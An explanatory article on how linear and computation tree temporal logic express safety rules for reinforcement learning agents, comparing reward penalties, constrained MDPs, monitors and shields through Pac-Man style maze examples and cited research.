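# Temporal logic safety rules for reinforcement learning agents: LTL, CTL and the rule "never within six steps of a ghost"

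## Learning agents, a grid with ghosts, and the difference between a penalty and a rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Because the reward is a number, a large enough gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Designers often want requirements that no amount of reward can override. For example, a warehouse robot should stay clear of people even if a shortcut past them would let it move more parcels. Researchers have expressed such requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must hold now, next, always or eventually. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single course of events, while computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching futures possible from a given moment.

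Researchers often test such rules on small grid games, such as a simplified version of Pac-Man. An agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts roam around it, and the game ends when a ghost touches the agent. A designer could penalize the agent heavily for contact, or could impose a rule such as "never come within six steps of a ghost". The penalty and the rule differ in kind, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

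### The maze as a Markov decision process

The game runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the *state*, which consists of its own cell, the cell of each ghost and the dots still on the board. It then picks an *action* (up, down, left or right). The game moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, which can be positive or negative. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), the Pac-Man agent earned 10 points for a dot and 500 for clearing the board, and lost 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it.

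The next state depends on chance as well as on the agent, since ghosts do not always turn the same way. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models this with states, actions, rewards, and, for every state and action, the probability of ending up in each possible next state. These probabilities include the ghosts' behavior. If a ghost turns left at a certain junction half the time, the model gives that move a transition probability of one half. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward function has the same restriction, which causes much of the trouble with penalties.

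A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. It may be fixed ("at this junction go left") or random ("go left with probability 0.7"). The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, ten points ten steps from now are worth about one point today.

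The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards at first, so it has to try different actions, which is called *exploration*. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the agent makes a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. Jansen and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so on average one move in twenty is random and chosen without regard to ghosts. If exactly one of the agent's four moves leads into a ghost, the agent will make that move with probability 0.05/4, or 1.25%, even if it has learned which one it is. Over fifty such situations, the chance of at least one collision is about 47%.

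### From a run to a trace

A state in an MDP is only an entry in a list, so a rule about ghosts requires a record of which states have a ghost nearby. A labelling function provides this record. It maps each state to the set of *atomic propositions*, or basic true-or-false statements, that are true there. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses two propositions for a game called MiniPacman. "Ghost" is true when the ghost and Pac-Man share a position, and "food" is true when Pac-Man picks up the food. Two propositions allow four labels: neither, "ghost" alone, "food" alone, or both.

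A distance rule needs a third proposition. Let "far" be true when every ghost is more than six steps from the agent, so that the nearest one is at least seven steps away. Now take a run of six states in which the distance to the nearest ghost is 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and finally 0, and in which the agent eats something in the second and fourth states. The labels along the run are

{far}, {far, food}, { }, {food}, { }, {ghost}.

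This sequence is the *trace* of the run. It omits everything else about the run, including the score, the route and which ghost caught the agent. Two runs with the same trace therefore satisfy the same LTL formulas, and a designer who never defined "far" cannot write a distance rule with these labels, however expressive the logic. The labels must also be accurate. If a sensor reports that a ghost is eight steps away when it is five steps away, the trace satisfies the rule even though the agent has broken it.

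### What a penalty permits

Suppose an agent counts only two of the amounts above, the 10 points for a dot and the 500-point penalty for being caught. A dot lies in a corridor where a ghost will catch the agent with probability p. If the agent gets the dot either way, going for it is worth 10 − 500p points on average. This is positive when p is below 2%, so the agent will accept any risk below that for one dot, and will do so again for the next. If each dot carries a 1% risk, the chance of collecting fifty dots without being caught is about 60%.

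A catch ends the game, so the agent also loses whatever it would still have earned, which lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. If the rest of the game is worth 500 points, the threshold falls from 2% to 1%. Raising the penalty also lowers the threshold. If we ignore the remaining rewards, a penalty of 5,000 points brings it to 0.2% and one of 50,000 points to 0.02%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

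In a given maze, a large penalty may still be enough. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so if at least one of them carries no risk, some penalty is large enough to make every risky one worse. But the designer has to know the maze well enough to find that penalty, and it can fail when the maze changes. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to rewards in general. Rewards suit problems in which every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy. It is much harder to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall, and a penalty that works in one environment may not work in the next.

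They also construct a case in which no penalty works. An agent trying to reach a goal has two actions. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for exactly one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters another bad state and stays there for ever. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

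Now try to obtain a₂ from a reward of +1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. An agent that is stuck for ever pays r + 0.8r + 0.64r + …, which adds up to 5r. Action a₁ costs r for certain, while a₂ costs 5r with probability p. At p = 0.1 the expected cost of a₂ is 0.5r, half that of a₁, and any r above 0.16 also outweighs the slightly smaller chance of reaching the goal. At p = 0.3 the expected cost of a₂ is 1.5r. A heavier penalty now makes a₂ look worse, and no positive r produces the right choice. (A negative r below −0.48 would do it, as Littman and colleagues remark in a footnote, but that amounts to paying the agent for bumping into things.)

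A penalty can fail to enforce a safety rule because a discounted reward adds up visits to bad states, whereas the rule distinguishes only between none and some. If some policy never visits a bad state, a large enough penalty can single it out. But when every policy carries some risk, the agent may have to choose between one certain visit and a small chance of many, and the policy with the highest reward may not be the one most likely to obey the rule. This can happen when the agent is penalized for every step it spends near a ghost, since it can pass a ghost in one step or be followed by one for thirty. Penalizing contact with a ghost avoids the problem, because contact ends the game and so happens at most once.

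Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes the example. The bit records whether the agent has entered a bad state, and the agent gets a reward of +1 only if it reaches the goal without having done so. Action a₁ then earns no reward and a₂ earns some, whatever the value of p. (The paper gives a₁ as the resulting choice, which must be a slip, since a₁ always fails the task.) Littman and colleagues derive such memory automatically from a logical formula. A reward can therefore express the task, provided someone first writes the formula, or its equivalent, and builds the extra state from it.

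Later work shows that the example is not an isolated case. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that for each of these, some tasks have no Markov reward. One example has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, which makes the forbidden policy optimal too. A suitable reward does exist if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than the forbidden one. The paper also gives algorithms that find a reward or establish that there is none. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives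 necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to exist for three classes of task (multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal).

Discounting causes a separate difficulty for tasks with no deadline. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that should eventually reach a target state. One action gets there at once with probability one half and otherwise never. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The second action is better for the task. But with a reward of 1 for each step in the target state, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first action has an expected return of 4.5 by their formulas and the second about 0.74. For any fixed discount factor, some ε gives the first action the higher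 return. This difficulty goes away when the number of steps is fixed, because the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end if the run satisfied the specification and 0 if it did not. An agent that maximises this reward maximises the probability of success, though that probability may still be well below 1.

A popular compromise keeps the reward for dots and counts harm separately as a cost. In a *constrained* MDP, the agent maximises its return subject to a ceiling on its expected discounted cost. The agent can no longer trade catches directly for dots, but Goodall and colleagues point out that the ceiling is still soft. It limits an average over runs, so with a cost of 1 per catch, no discounting and a ceiling of 0.05, a ghost may catch the agent in one game out of twenty. Discounting loosens the ceiling further, because the agent can reduce the cost of its violations by delaying them.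 At a cost discount of 0.9, a catch at step 44 adds less than 0.01. A ceiling of exactly zero would amount to a rule again, but the usual training methods do not hold an agent to any ceiling while it learns. The popular primal-dual methods, which adjust a weight on the cost during training, often produce many violations along the way.

### Keeping the rule during learning

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification during both learning and execution. The requirement to satisfy the specification during learning sets this definition apart. "Optimal" has to mean the best among the policies that satisfy the specification.

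An agent learns that a move carries a penalty of −500 only by making the move, probably many times, since each experience shifts its estimates only part of the way. Jansen and colleagues note that ghosts keep catching ordinary Pac-Man learners while they explore, and that their scores are very poor. This does no harm in a video game. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, likewise accept unsafe trial moves in simulation but not in reality. They add that the problem is most acute for agents that learn online or throughout their working life, because such an agent may act unsafely before its training has converged. A guarantee that covers only the final policy is of little use for an agent that never stops learning.

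The definition also rules out letting the agent learn by experience which actions respect the rule. Littman and colleagues argue that this fails even when mistakes are harmless. Suppose an agent must stay in a good state for ever and can choose between two actions, each of which keeps it there with some probability per step. If one probability is exactly 1 and the other is slightly lower, the agent must find out which action has probability 1, because only that one will do. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 from one just below it. If a ghost strikes in a corridor once in a thousand passes on average, the chance of seeing no strikes in a thousand passes is still more than a third. Their remedy, geometric LTL or GLTL, gives every temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at each step. "Always" then means "for a random stretch of time", which an agent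 can learn to satisfy approximately but which is no longer an absolute rule.

An agent that must obey an absolute rule from its first move therefore needs knowledge from outside its experience. Alshiekh and colleagues provide this knowledge as a coarse model of what the environment might do. They use the model and the rule to compute a shield, a component that withholds or replaces dangerous actions. The guarantee that the agent will obey the rule is only as reliable as the model, but it does not depend on how quickly the agent learns.

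### Where the two logics came from

Both logics were designed for reasoning about programs rather than learning agents. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Many programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run indefinitely, so they have to be judged by how they behave while running rather than by a final output. For example, two processes must never write to the same file at once, and every request must eventually get an answer. In 1981, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic, whose formulas refer to the tree of possible continuations from a state. They also gave an algorithm for testing whether a finite model of a program satisfies a formula, a procedure now known as model checking.

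Most of this carries over to the maze with little change. Labeled states replace program states, and a run of the game replaces an execution. But unlike a program under test, a learning agent keeps revising its policy, so a check made today may not apply to the policy it follows tomorrow.

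## What LTL can say about a single run

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions such as "far" with a few operators that refer to later moments of the same trace. Each operator has an exact definition, which is useful because English rules about time are often ambiguous. For example, "No dot before the key" does not specify whether the agent ever has to find the key.

### Syntax and semantics

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, build every formula from six forms:

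true, a, ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ, φ U ψ

Here a is any atomic proposition, and φ and ψ are shorter formulas. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", X means "next" and U means "until". The other logical connectives can be defined using ¬ and ∧. For example, φ → ψ ("φ implies ψ") abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true whenever φ is false. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Some papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

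Number the labels of an infinite trace w as w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, and write w[i…] for what remains after dropping the first i of them. The following clauses settle whether w satisfies a formula:

- w satisfies a if a belongs to w₀.
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ.
- w satisfies φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both φ and ψ.
- w satisfies X φ if w[1…] satisfies φ.
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is some j ≥ 0 such that w[j…] satisfies ψ, and w[i…] satisfies φ for every i from 0 to j − 1.

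F φ therefore holds if φ holds at some position from now on, and G φ holds if φ holds at every position from now on. "From now on" includes the present, since j may be 0. φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some position from now on, but φ need not hold at that position.

A game of Pac-Man ends, but these definitions need an infinite trace, so a common convention is to repeat the last label forever. This convention gives the following values for the six-step run from the previous section, in which a ghost closes in and catches the agent.

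| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | {far} | {far, food} | { } | {food} | { } | {ghost} |
| far | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| X food | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| F food | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| far U food | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| G far | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| G ¬far | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

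The trace as a whole satisfies a formula if the entry at position 0 is "yes". This run therefore satisfies X food, F food and far U food, but not G far.

Such a table is easiest to fill in from right to left. F food is true at a position if food is true there or F food is true at the next position. The agent eats nothing more from position 4 onwards, so F food is false there. It is true at position 3, where the agent eats, and at every earlier position. The formula far U food is true at a position if food is true there, or if far is true there and far U food is true at the next position. It is false at position 2 because the agent has yet to eat and a ghost is only five steps away. It is true at position 3, even though the ghost is closer still, because far only has to be true before the agent eats, and the agent eats at that position.

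Operators can nest. G (far ∨ X far) holds if, at every position, the agent is far from all ghosts either now or one step later, so it never spends two consecutive steps within range of a ghost. The run above breaks this rule at position 2, since "far" is false at positions 2 and 3. The order of nested operators matters. G F home holds if the agent is at home infinitely often. F G home holds if the agent is at home at every position from some point on. An agent that comes home every evening and leaves every morning satisfies G F home but not F G home.

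### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Some violations are certain after finitely many steps. In the run above, G far is false by position 2, whatever happens afterwards. The first three labels, {far}, {far, food}, { }, are therefore a *bad prefix* for G far, meaning a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the formula. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

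Whether a rule is a safety or a liveness property depends only on the rule, not on the environment, because the continuations in these definitions include all sequences of labels, even those that the maze makes impossible. For example, F exit is a liveness property even if the game ends when a ghost catches the agent, because the formula allows the label {exit} to follow the label {ghost}.

Five maze rules illustrate the classification. "Key" is true when the agent picks up the key, "near" when it has just had a near miss with a ghost, and "retreat" when its latest move took it further from the nearest ghost.

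| Rule | Formula | Class | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay far from ghosts | G far | safety | any that contain a label without "far" |
| Eventually reach the exit | F exit | liveness | none |
| No dot before the key | ¬food W key | safety | any in which the agent eats before it has the key |
| After a near miss, retreat for three steps | G (near → (X retreat ∧ XX retreat ∧ XXX retreat)) | safety | any with a near miss and, within the next three steps, a move that is not a retreat |
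| Keep returning home | G F home | liveness | none |

The rule about the key needs a new operator, W, or "weak until". φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so it also accepts traces in which φ holds for ever and ψ never happens. With the ordinary until, ¬food U key would oblige the agent to find the key. An agent that never finds it and never eats would break the formula, although it has done nothing that the English sentence forbids. (Both versions let the agent pick up the key and eat in the same step. A designer who objects to that has to add a condition.)

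The version with U is equivalent to (¬food W key) ∧ F key, the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, but is itself neither. It has bad prefixes, those in which the agent eats before finding the key, so it isn't a liveness property. It isn't a safety property either, because the trace in which the agent neither eats nor finds the key violates it without having a bad prefix. Every LTL formula can be split in this way, and *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) bases its learning method on this fact.

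A deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. G F home lets the agent stay away for any number of steps, as long as it always comes back. If the designer wants the agent to be at home at least once in any fifty consecutive steps, the formula is G (home ∨ X home ∨ … ), with one term for each of the fifty positions. Any finite run containing fifty labels in a row without "home" is then a bad prefix. Designers who write "eventually" often have a deadline in mind, which they can state in the formula this way.

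### Invariants and rules that depend on history

G far is an *invariant*, an especially simple kind of safety rule. It has the form G p, where p contains no temporal operators, so one can check each state separately. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. They contrast this with the rule that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. Seeing that the valve is closed now isn't enough to tell whether the rule has been broken, because that depends on when it opened.

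"No dot before the key" is not an invariant either. Suppose two agents eat the same dot in the same cell, but only one of them picked up the key earlier. Both now have the label {food}, but the agent without the key has broken the rule. One bit of memory is enough to tell them apart. The retreat rule needs a counter with four values, which resets to three at every near miss, even during a retreat, and falls by one with each retreating step until it reaches zero.

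The proposition "retreat" compares the present distance to a ghost with the previous one, so a labelling function that takes only the present positions as input cannot compute it. The designer can fix this by adding the previous distance to the state. Alshiekh and colleagues put the agent's actions into the trace alongside the state labels, so their formulas can refer directly to what the agent does.

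They also observe that an older definition of safe exploration, which requires that the learner never visit an undesirable state, covers only invariants. However, adding enough memory to the state, of the kind that Littman and colleagues derive from a formula, turns every safety rule into an invariant of the enlarged model.

### The valve formula

The fullest example of a history-dependent rule in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper concerns a hot-water tank. The tank holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at up to one litre per second, and flows in at one to two litres per second while the inflow valve is open. Each second the controller chooses between two actions, "open" and "close". Frequent switching wears out the valve, so the controller has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is

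G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The condition open ∧ X close holds at position i, just before a switch, when the controller chooses "open" at i and "close" at i + 1. The consequence XX close ∧ XXX close then requires "close" at positions i + 2 and i + 3 as well. The condition already includes the first "close", so the consequence needs only two terms to make three seconds. In any second that doesn't precede a switch from open to closed, the condition is false and the implication is automatically true. The outer G applies the implication at every position, so it covers every switch in the run.

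In the sequence open, close, close, open, the condition is true at position 0. XX close is also true because the action at position 2 is "close", but XXX close is false because the controller reopens the valve at position 3, so these four actions are a bad prefix. The sequence open, close, close, close, open satisfies this part of the specification so far.

The same formula with "open" and "close" exchanged covers the switch in the other direction. The full specification combines both formulas with two invariants, G (level > 0) and G (level < 100), so that the tank never runs dry or overflows.

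The formula is slightly weaker than the English rule at the start of the trace. If the first action is "close" and the second is "open", the valve has been closed for only one recorded second, but the formula still holds because the trace contains no switch from open to closed. This is reasonable if the valve was closed before recording began. If it wasn't, the designer has to add a clause for the first few steps.

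X also has a practical weakness, because LTL measures time only in steps and a fixed delay takes one term per step. In this example, a minimum of three minutes would need 179 terms after the arrow instead of two. If an engineer later lets the controller act every half second without changing the formula, the minimum falls from three seconds to one and a half.

### No probabilities, degrees or alternatives

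An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it cannot express the requirement that the agent stay far from ghosts with 99% probability. Researchers compute such probabilities outside the logic. Jackermeier and Abate define the satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy π as the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. This probability depends on both the policy and the environment.

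In a finite MDP, if an agent satisfies a safety rule with probability 1, no possible run violates it. Any violation has a bad prefix, and every finite sequence of possible moves has positive probability, so a possible violation would bring the probability of satisfaction below 1. The same does not hold for liveness. Suppose an agent stands next to the exit and leaves with probability one half at each step. It eventually leaves with probability 1, but the run in which it stays forever is possible and violates F exit.

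LTL also has no degrees of violation. G far is equally false for a run in which a ghost comes within five steps once and a run in which ghosts follow the agent for an hour. A designer wants this from an absolute rule, but it gives a learner little guidance, because it treats nearly keeping the rule the same as ignoring it. Manganaris and colleagues therefore use Signal Temporal Logic, an extension in which each atomic proposition is a number computed from the state, and each formula has a *robustness* value that is positive when the run satisfies it and negative when the run violates it. If "far" becomes the distance to the nearest ghost minus six, the robustness of G far is the lowest value along the run. The run in the table, with distances 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0, has a robustness of −6, while a run whose closest encounter was at five steps has −1.

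Finally, a trace contains only what happened. G F home requires the agent to keep going home, which may be more than a designer wants. The weaker requirement that the agent always *could* go home, whether or not it does, concerns possible futures outside the run. No LTL formula expresses this requirement, so it needs CTL.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor is a program that reads the labels one at a time and raises an alarm when a rule is certainly broken. For a safety rule it only has to recognise bad prefixes, so every violation triggers the alarm after finitely many steps. A monitor for G far raises the alarm at the first label without "far", and one for the valve rule has to store the last few actions.

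No monitor can do this for F exit. Even after a million steps without "exit", the next label might contain it, so an alarm would be premature. A monitor that also has a map of the maze may be able to do better, because it can detect that the agent has fallen into a pit with no way out and will never reach the exit. But it is then detecting a breach of the safety rule "never enter a place from which the exit is out of reach", which follows from F exit and the map together.

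A finite run can confirm F exit, which is true once the agent reaches the exit, whatever happens later, but it cannot confirm G far, because far could still become false. No finite run can confirm or refute G F home.

This asymmetry largely explains why hard constraints usually come from the safety fragment of LTL. A component that decides whether to block the agent's next move needs a rule that a particular move can break. F exit on its own never forbids a move, since the agent can always go to the exit later. Alshiekh and colleagues restrict their shields to safety specifications for algorithmic reasons. Known procedures test whether an LTL formula defines a safety property and, if so, translate it into a finite automaton that tracks violations. A shield also has to look ahead, because recognising a bad prefix only as it is completed is too late to prevent it.

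Safety rules alone do not guarantee progress. If ghosts cannot enter some distant part of the maze, an agent can satisfy G far, the key rule and the retreat rule by waiting there forever, and never finish the game. The reward, rather than these rules, trains a shielded agent to collect dots.

### Which formulas learning systems can handle

Other researchers have trained agents to satisfy the liveness part of a formula as well. The most common approach is to translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Because acceptance can depend on the whole infinite run, these automata can represent G F home as well as G far.

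Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL accepts any LTL formula in principle. During training, the agent practises random sequences of labels to reach and labels to avoid. Given a formula after training, which it may never have seen, it follows a sequence extracted from the formula's automaton. Most earlier systems for unfamiliar formulas were limited to tasks that end after finitely many steps, but DeepLTL also handles recurrence (G F) and persistence (F G). On one recurrence task in a 7 × 7 grid of letters, it completed an average of 17.8 cycles per episode, compared with 6.7 for the only earlier system Jackermeier and Abate found that could attempt such formulas.

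*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which also covers recurrence and persistence. Its grammar has F, G and U but not X, so it cannot express the valve rule or the retreat rule. Suppose that after a near miss an agent retreats for either one step or three, then stands still. Only the run with three retreating steps satisfies the retreat rule, but the two traces differ only in how often a label repeats, and formulas without X cannot detect that difference.

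GenZ-LTL works towards one subgoal at a time and treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint. Guo and colleagues justify this with the formula ¬a U b. If a comes before b, the run has a bad prefix and nothing the agent does afterwards can make the formula true, so no amount of progress should outweigh the risk. They compared their system with DeepLTL on a task in which a simulated robot has to keep visiting blue and green zones and never touch a yellow or magenta one, in runs ten times as long as the training episodes. GenZ-LTL still touched a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL. It also completed more rounds of the two required zones, about 55 per run against 30, so it did not avoid the forbidden zones by standing still.

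Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, the method of Manganaris and colleagues, covers the smaller class of formulas that a *deterministic* Büchi automaton can represent. Such an automaton has exactly one possible move for each label it reads. All five maze rules in the table belong to this class, but F G home does not. For each state of the automaton, the method extracts one condition that must stay true and one that the agent must eventually make true. It trains one network to predict the lowest robustness of the safety condition over the rest of the run, and another to predict the reward. Among the actions whose predicted robustness is positive, the agent picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

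In the same paper, Manganaris and colleagues tested a variant that adds up violations instead of checking whether there are any. They replaced the lowest robustness with the usual discounted sum of costs and used the best of four cost limits. Across their tasks with safety conditions, the success rate fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because results varied widely between runs and the paper's main table implies a rate of 87.5% for the full method on the non-looping tasks with safety conditions. However, neither issue could account for such a large difference.

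Both 2025 papers had to evaluate infinite tasks on finite runs, and they measured the safety and liveness parts of the formula differently. Guo and colleagues report how often the agent violated the safety part, but for the liveness part they can only count how often it made progress. Manganaris and colleagues count a run of a task that loops forever as successful if the agent was never unsafe and completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps. An agent that completed one loop and then stopped would pass this test but violate the formula.

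None of the three systems keeps the agent from breaking its formula while it learns. DeepLTL ends the training episode with a reward of −1 when the agent reaches a forbidden label, and GenZ-LTL also ends the episode at a violation. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning explores with random moves and has to learn its safety predictions during training. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge that shields enforce safety more robustly, but they avoid shields because these require a model and their method is meant to learn without one.

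## What CTL adds: futures that remain possible

A rule that the agent must always be able to go home covers moves the agent could make as well as those it does make. To express such rules, computation tree logic (CTL) adds two symbols, A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path".

### The computation tree

Removing the rewards and probabilities from the maze's MDP leaves a finite labelled graph, known as a Kripke structure. The graph keeps the MDP's states and labels, and it has an arrow from one state to another whenever some action can lead there with positive probability. Every state needs at least one outgoing arrow, so a state in which the game has ended gets an arrow to itself. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows.

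The *computation tree* of a state contains all the paths that start there. The state is the root, its children are the possible states one step later, and the tree continues this way without end. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, give the tree a separate node for every finite sequence of moves, so one maze state can appear many times, once for each way of reaching it. A CTL formula describes the root state, and its truth can depend on the whole tree, whereas an LTL formula describes only the trace of a single path.

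CTL keeps the atomic propositions and the connectives ¬ and ∧, but each temporal operator must have a quantifier directly in front of it. Four of the resulting pairs matter most for the maze:

- AG φ holds at a state if φ holds everywhere on every path from that state.
- EG φ holds if φ holds everywhere on at least one path.
- AF φ holds if every path reaches a state where φ holds.
- EF φ holds if at least one path reaches such a state.

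X and U take quantifiers in the same way. For example, EX φ means that φ holds in at least one possible next state. The two quantifiers are linked through negation: AG φ is equivalent to ¬EF ¬φ, and AF φ is equivalent to ¬EG ¬φ.

An example maze has four states. In the corridor, labelled {far}, the agent can wait or walk to a junction. The junction has the empty label { }, and from there the agent moves either to a refuge, labelled {far, refuge}, or to a caught state, labelled {ghost}. The refuge and the caught state each have only one arrow, which leads back to the same state.

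| Formula | Corridor | Junction | Refuge | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG far | no | no | yes | no |
| EG far | yes | no | yes | no |
| AF refuge | no | no | yes | no |
| EF refuge | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AG EF refuge | no | no | yes | no |

In the corridor, EG far holds because the agent can wait there for ever, and AF refuge fails partly for the same reason. The last row, AG EF refuge, combines two pairs. EF refuge means that the agent can reach the refuge from its current state, and AG requires this to be true in every state on every path. AG EF refuge fails in the corridor because one path leads to the caught state, from which the agent cannot reach the refuge.

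### Where the two logics agree

By convention, a maze satisfies an LTL formula if every path from the starting state does. G far and AG far are therefore equivalent, since both require "far" at every position of every path from the start, and therefore in every state that play can reach. Kfoury (2018), in *Model-Checking*, lists this equivalence for a generic proposition, along with the equivalence of G (p → F q) and AG (p → AF q). The designer can therefore write "after every near miss, eventually reach a refuge" in either logic, and the ghost rule is no reason to prefer CTL.

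Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, gives a test for whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent. If it has one, then deleting all its path quantifiers produces one. Deleting them from AG far gives G far, which is equivalent. Deleting them from AG EF refuge gives G F refuge, which requires actual visits to the refuge. An agent that waits forever outside an open refuge violates G F refuge but satisfies AG EF refuge, because it could always enter. The two formulas are therefore not equivalent, so AG EF refuge has no LTL equivalent.

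### A refuge that always remains reachable

There is also a direct proof, which Gordon presents in his Cambridge lecture slides and credits to a textbook by Huth and Ryan. It uses a maze with only two states, a corridor and a refuge. The corridor has arrows to itself and to the refuge, and the refuge has an arrow only to itself. This maze satisfies AG EF refuge, since the agent is always either in the refuge or one step away.

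If some LTL formula φ expressed the same rule, every path in this maze would satisfy φ. If we delete the arrow from the corridor to the refuge, the only path left from the corridor is the one on which the agent waits for ever. That path was also in the original maze, so it satisfies φ, and therefore the smaller maze does too. But the agent can no longer reach the refuge, so AG EF refuge is false. Therefore, no LTL formula can express the rule.

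The failure of an LTL formula can show that a refuge is reachable from the start, but not that one always remains reachable. If a maze fails G ¬refuge, then some path reaches a refuge, so EF refuge holds at the start. Restoring the deleted arrow and adding a third state, a sealed room, shows why this reasoning doesn't extend to AG EF refuge. The room has the same label as the corridor, an arrow leading in from the corridor, and no way out. The possible traces from the corridor don't change, because being locked in produces the same labels as waiting in the corridor. As Katoen states, two systems with the same traces satisfy the same LTL formulas. Yet AG EF refuge holds without the sealed room and fails with it, so even a complete list of a maze's traces may not show whether a refuge always remains reachable.

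### Staying far from some point on

LTL can also express rules that CTL cannot. F G far requires that, from some point on, the agent always be far from every ghost. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG far, is stronger. Starting from its first state, the following three-state graph satisfies F G far but not AF AG far. The first state is labeled {far} and has arrows to itself and to the second. The second is labeled { } and has a single arrow to the third. The third is labeled {far} and has an arrow to itself.

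Every path from the first state satisfies F G far, because the agent either stays in the first state forever and is always far, or passes through the second state once and is far afterwards. AF AG far is false, however, because of the path that stays in the first state. AG far is false at every step of that path, since the agent can still move to the second state, so the path never reaches a state where AG far holds.

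This rules out one translation, but another might still work. Kfoury notes, for example, that F X p isn't equivalent to AF AX p but is equivalent to AX AF p. A full proof that CTL can't express F G far has to exclude every CTL formula, and Gordon calls the proof tricky.

One way to prove that CTL cannot express the LTL formula F G far uses automata. According to *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005), every CTL formula can be translated into the alternation-free μ-calculus, a logic that defines sets of states by repeated approximation. An LTL formula has an equivalent in that calculus only if some deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. So it is enough to show that no such automaton exists for F G far.

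If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy F G far, it would reach a marked state after reading enough labels with "far", because a trace that is always far satisfies the formula. After one label without "far", enough further labels with "far" would bring it to a marked state again, because a trace with only one lapse also satisfies the formula. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many lapses, which violates F G far, but the automaton accepts it because it passes through marked states infinitely often. The argument depends on determinism, which ensures that later labels cannot change which marked states the automaton has already visited.

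The same gap affects assumptions about the ghosts. Suppose a ghost moves in and out of a doorway at random. The graph has no probabilities, so it includes a path on which the ghost stands in the doorway forever, and that path alone makes AF refuge false. In LTL the designer can add a premise by writing (G F ¬blocked) → F refuge, which means that if the doorway is clear again and again, the agent eventually reaches the refuge. CTL has no equivalent formula. Gordon explains that CTL model checkers instead build such fairness assumptions into the checking algorithm.

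### What blocking actions does to each kind of rule

A shield that blocks actions deletes arrows from the graph. Ehlers and colleagues define a strategy this way, as a function that takes the history and the current state and returns the allowed next states, always at least one. Every path that remains was already in the graph, so blocking actions cannot break a rule that requires something of every path. A designer who has secured G far can add a shield for the key rule without checking G far again, as long as the two shields together always leave the agent at least one action.

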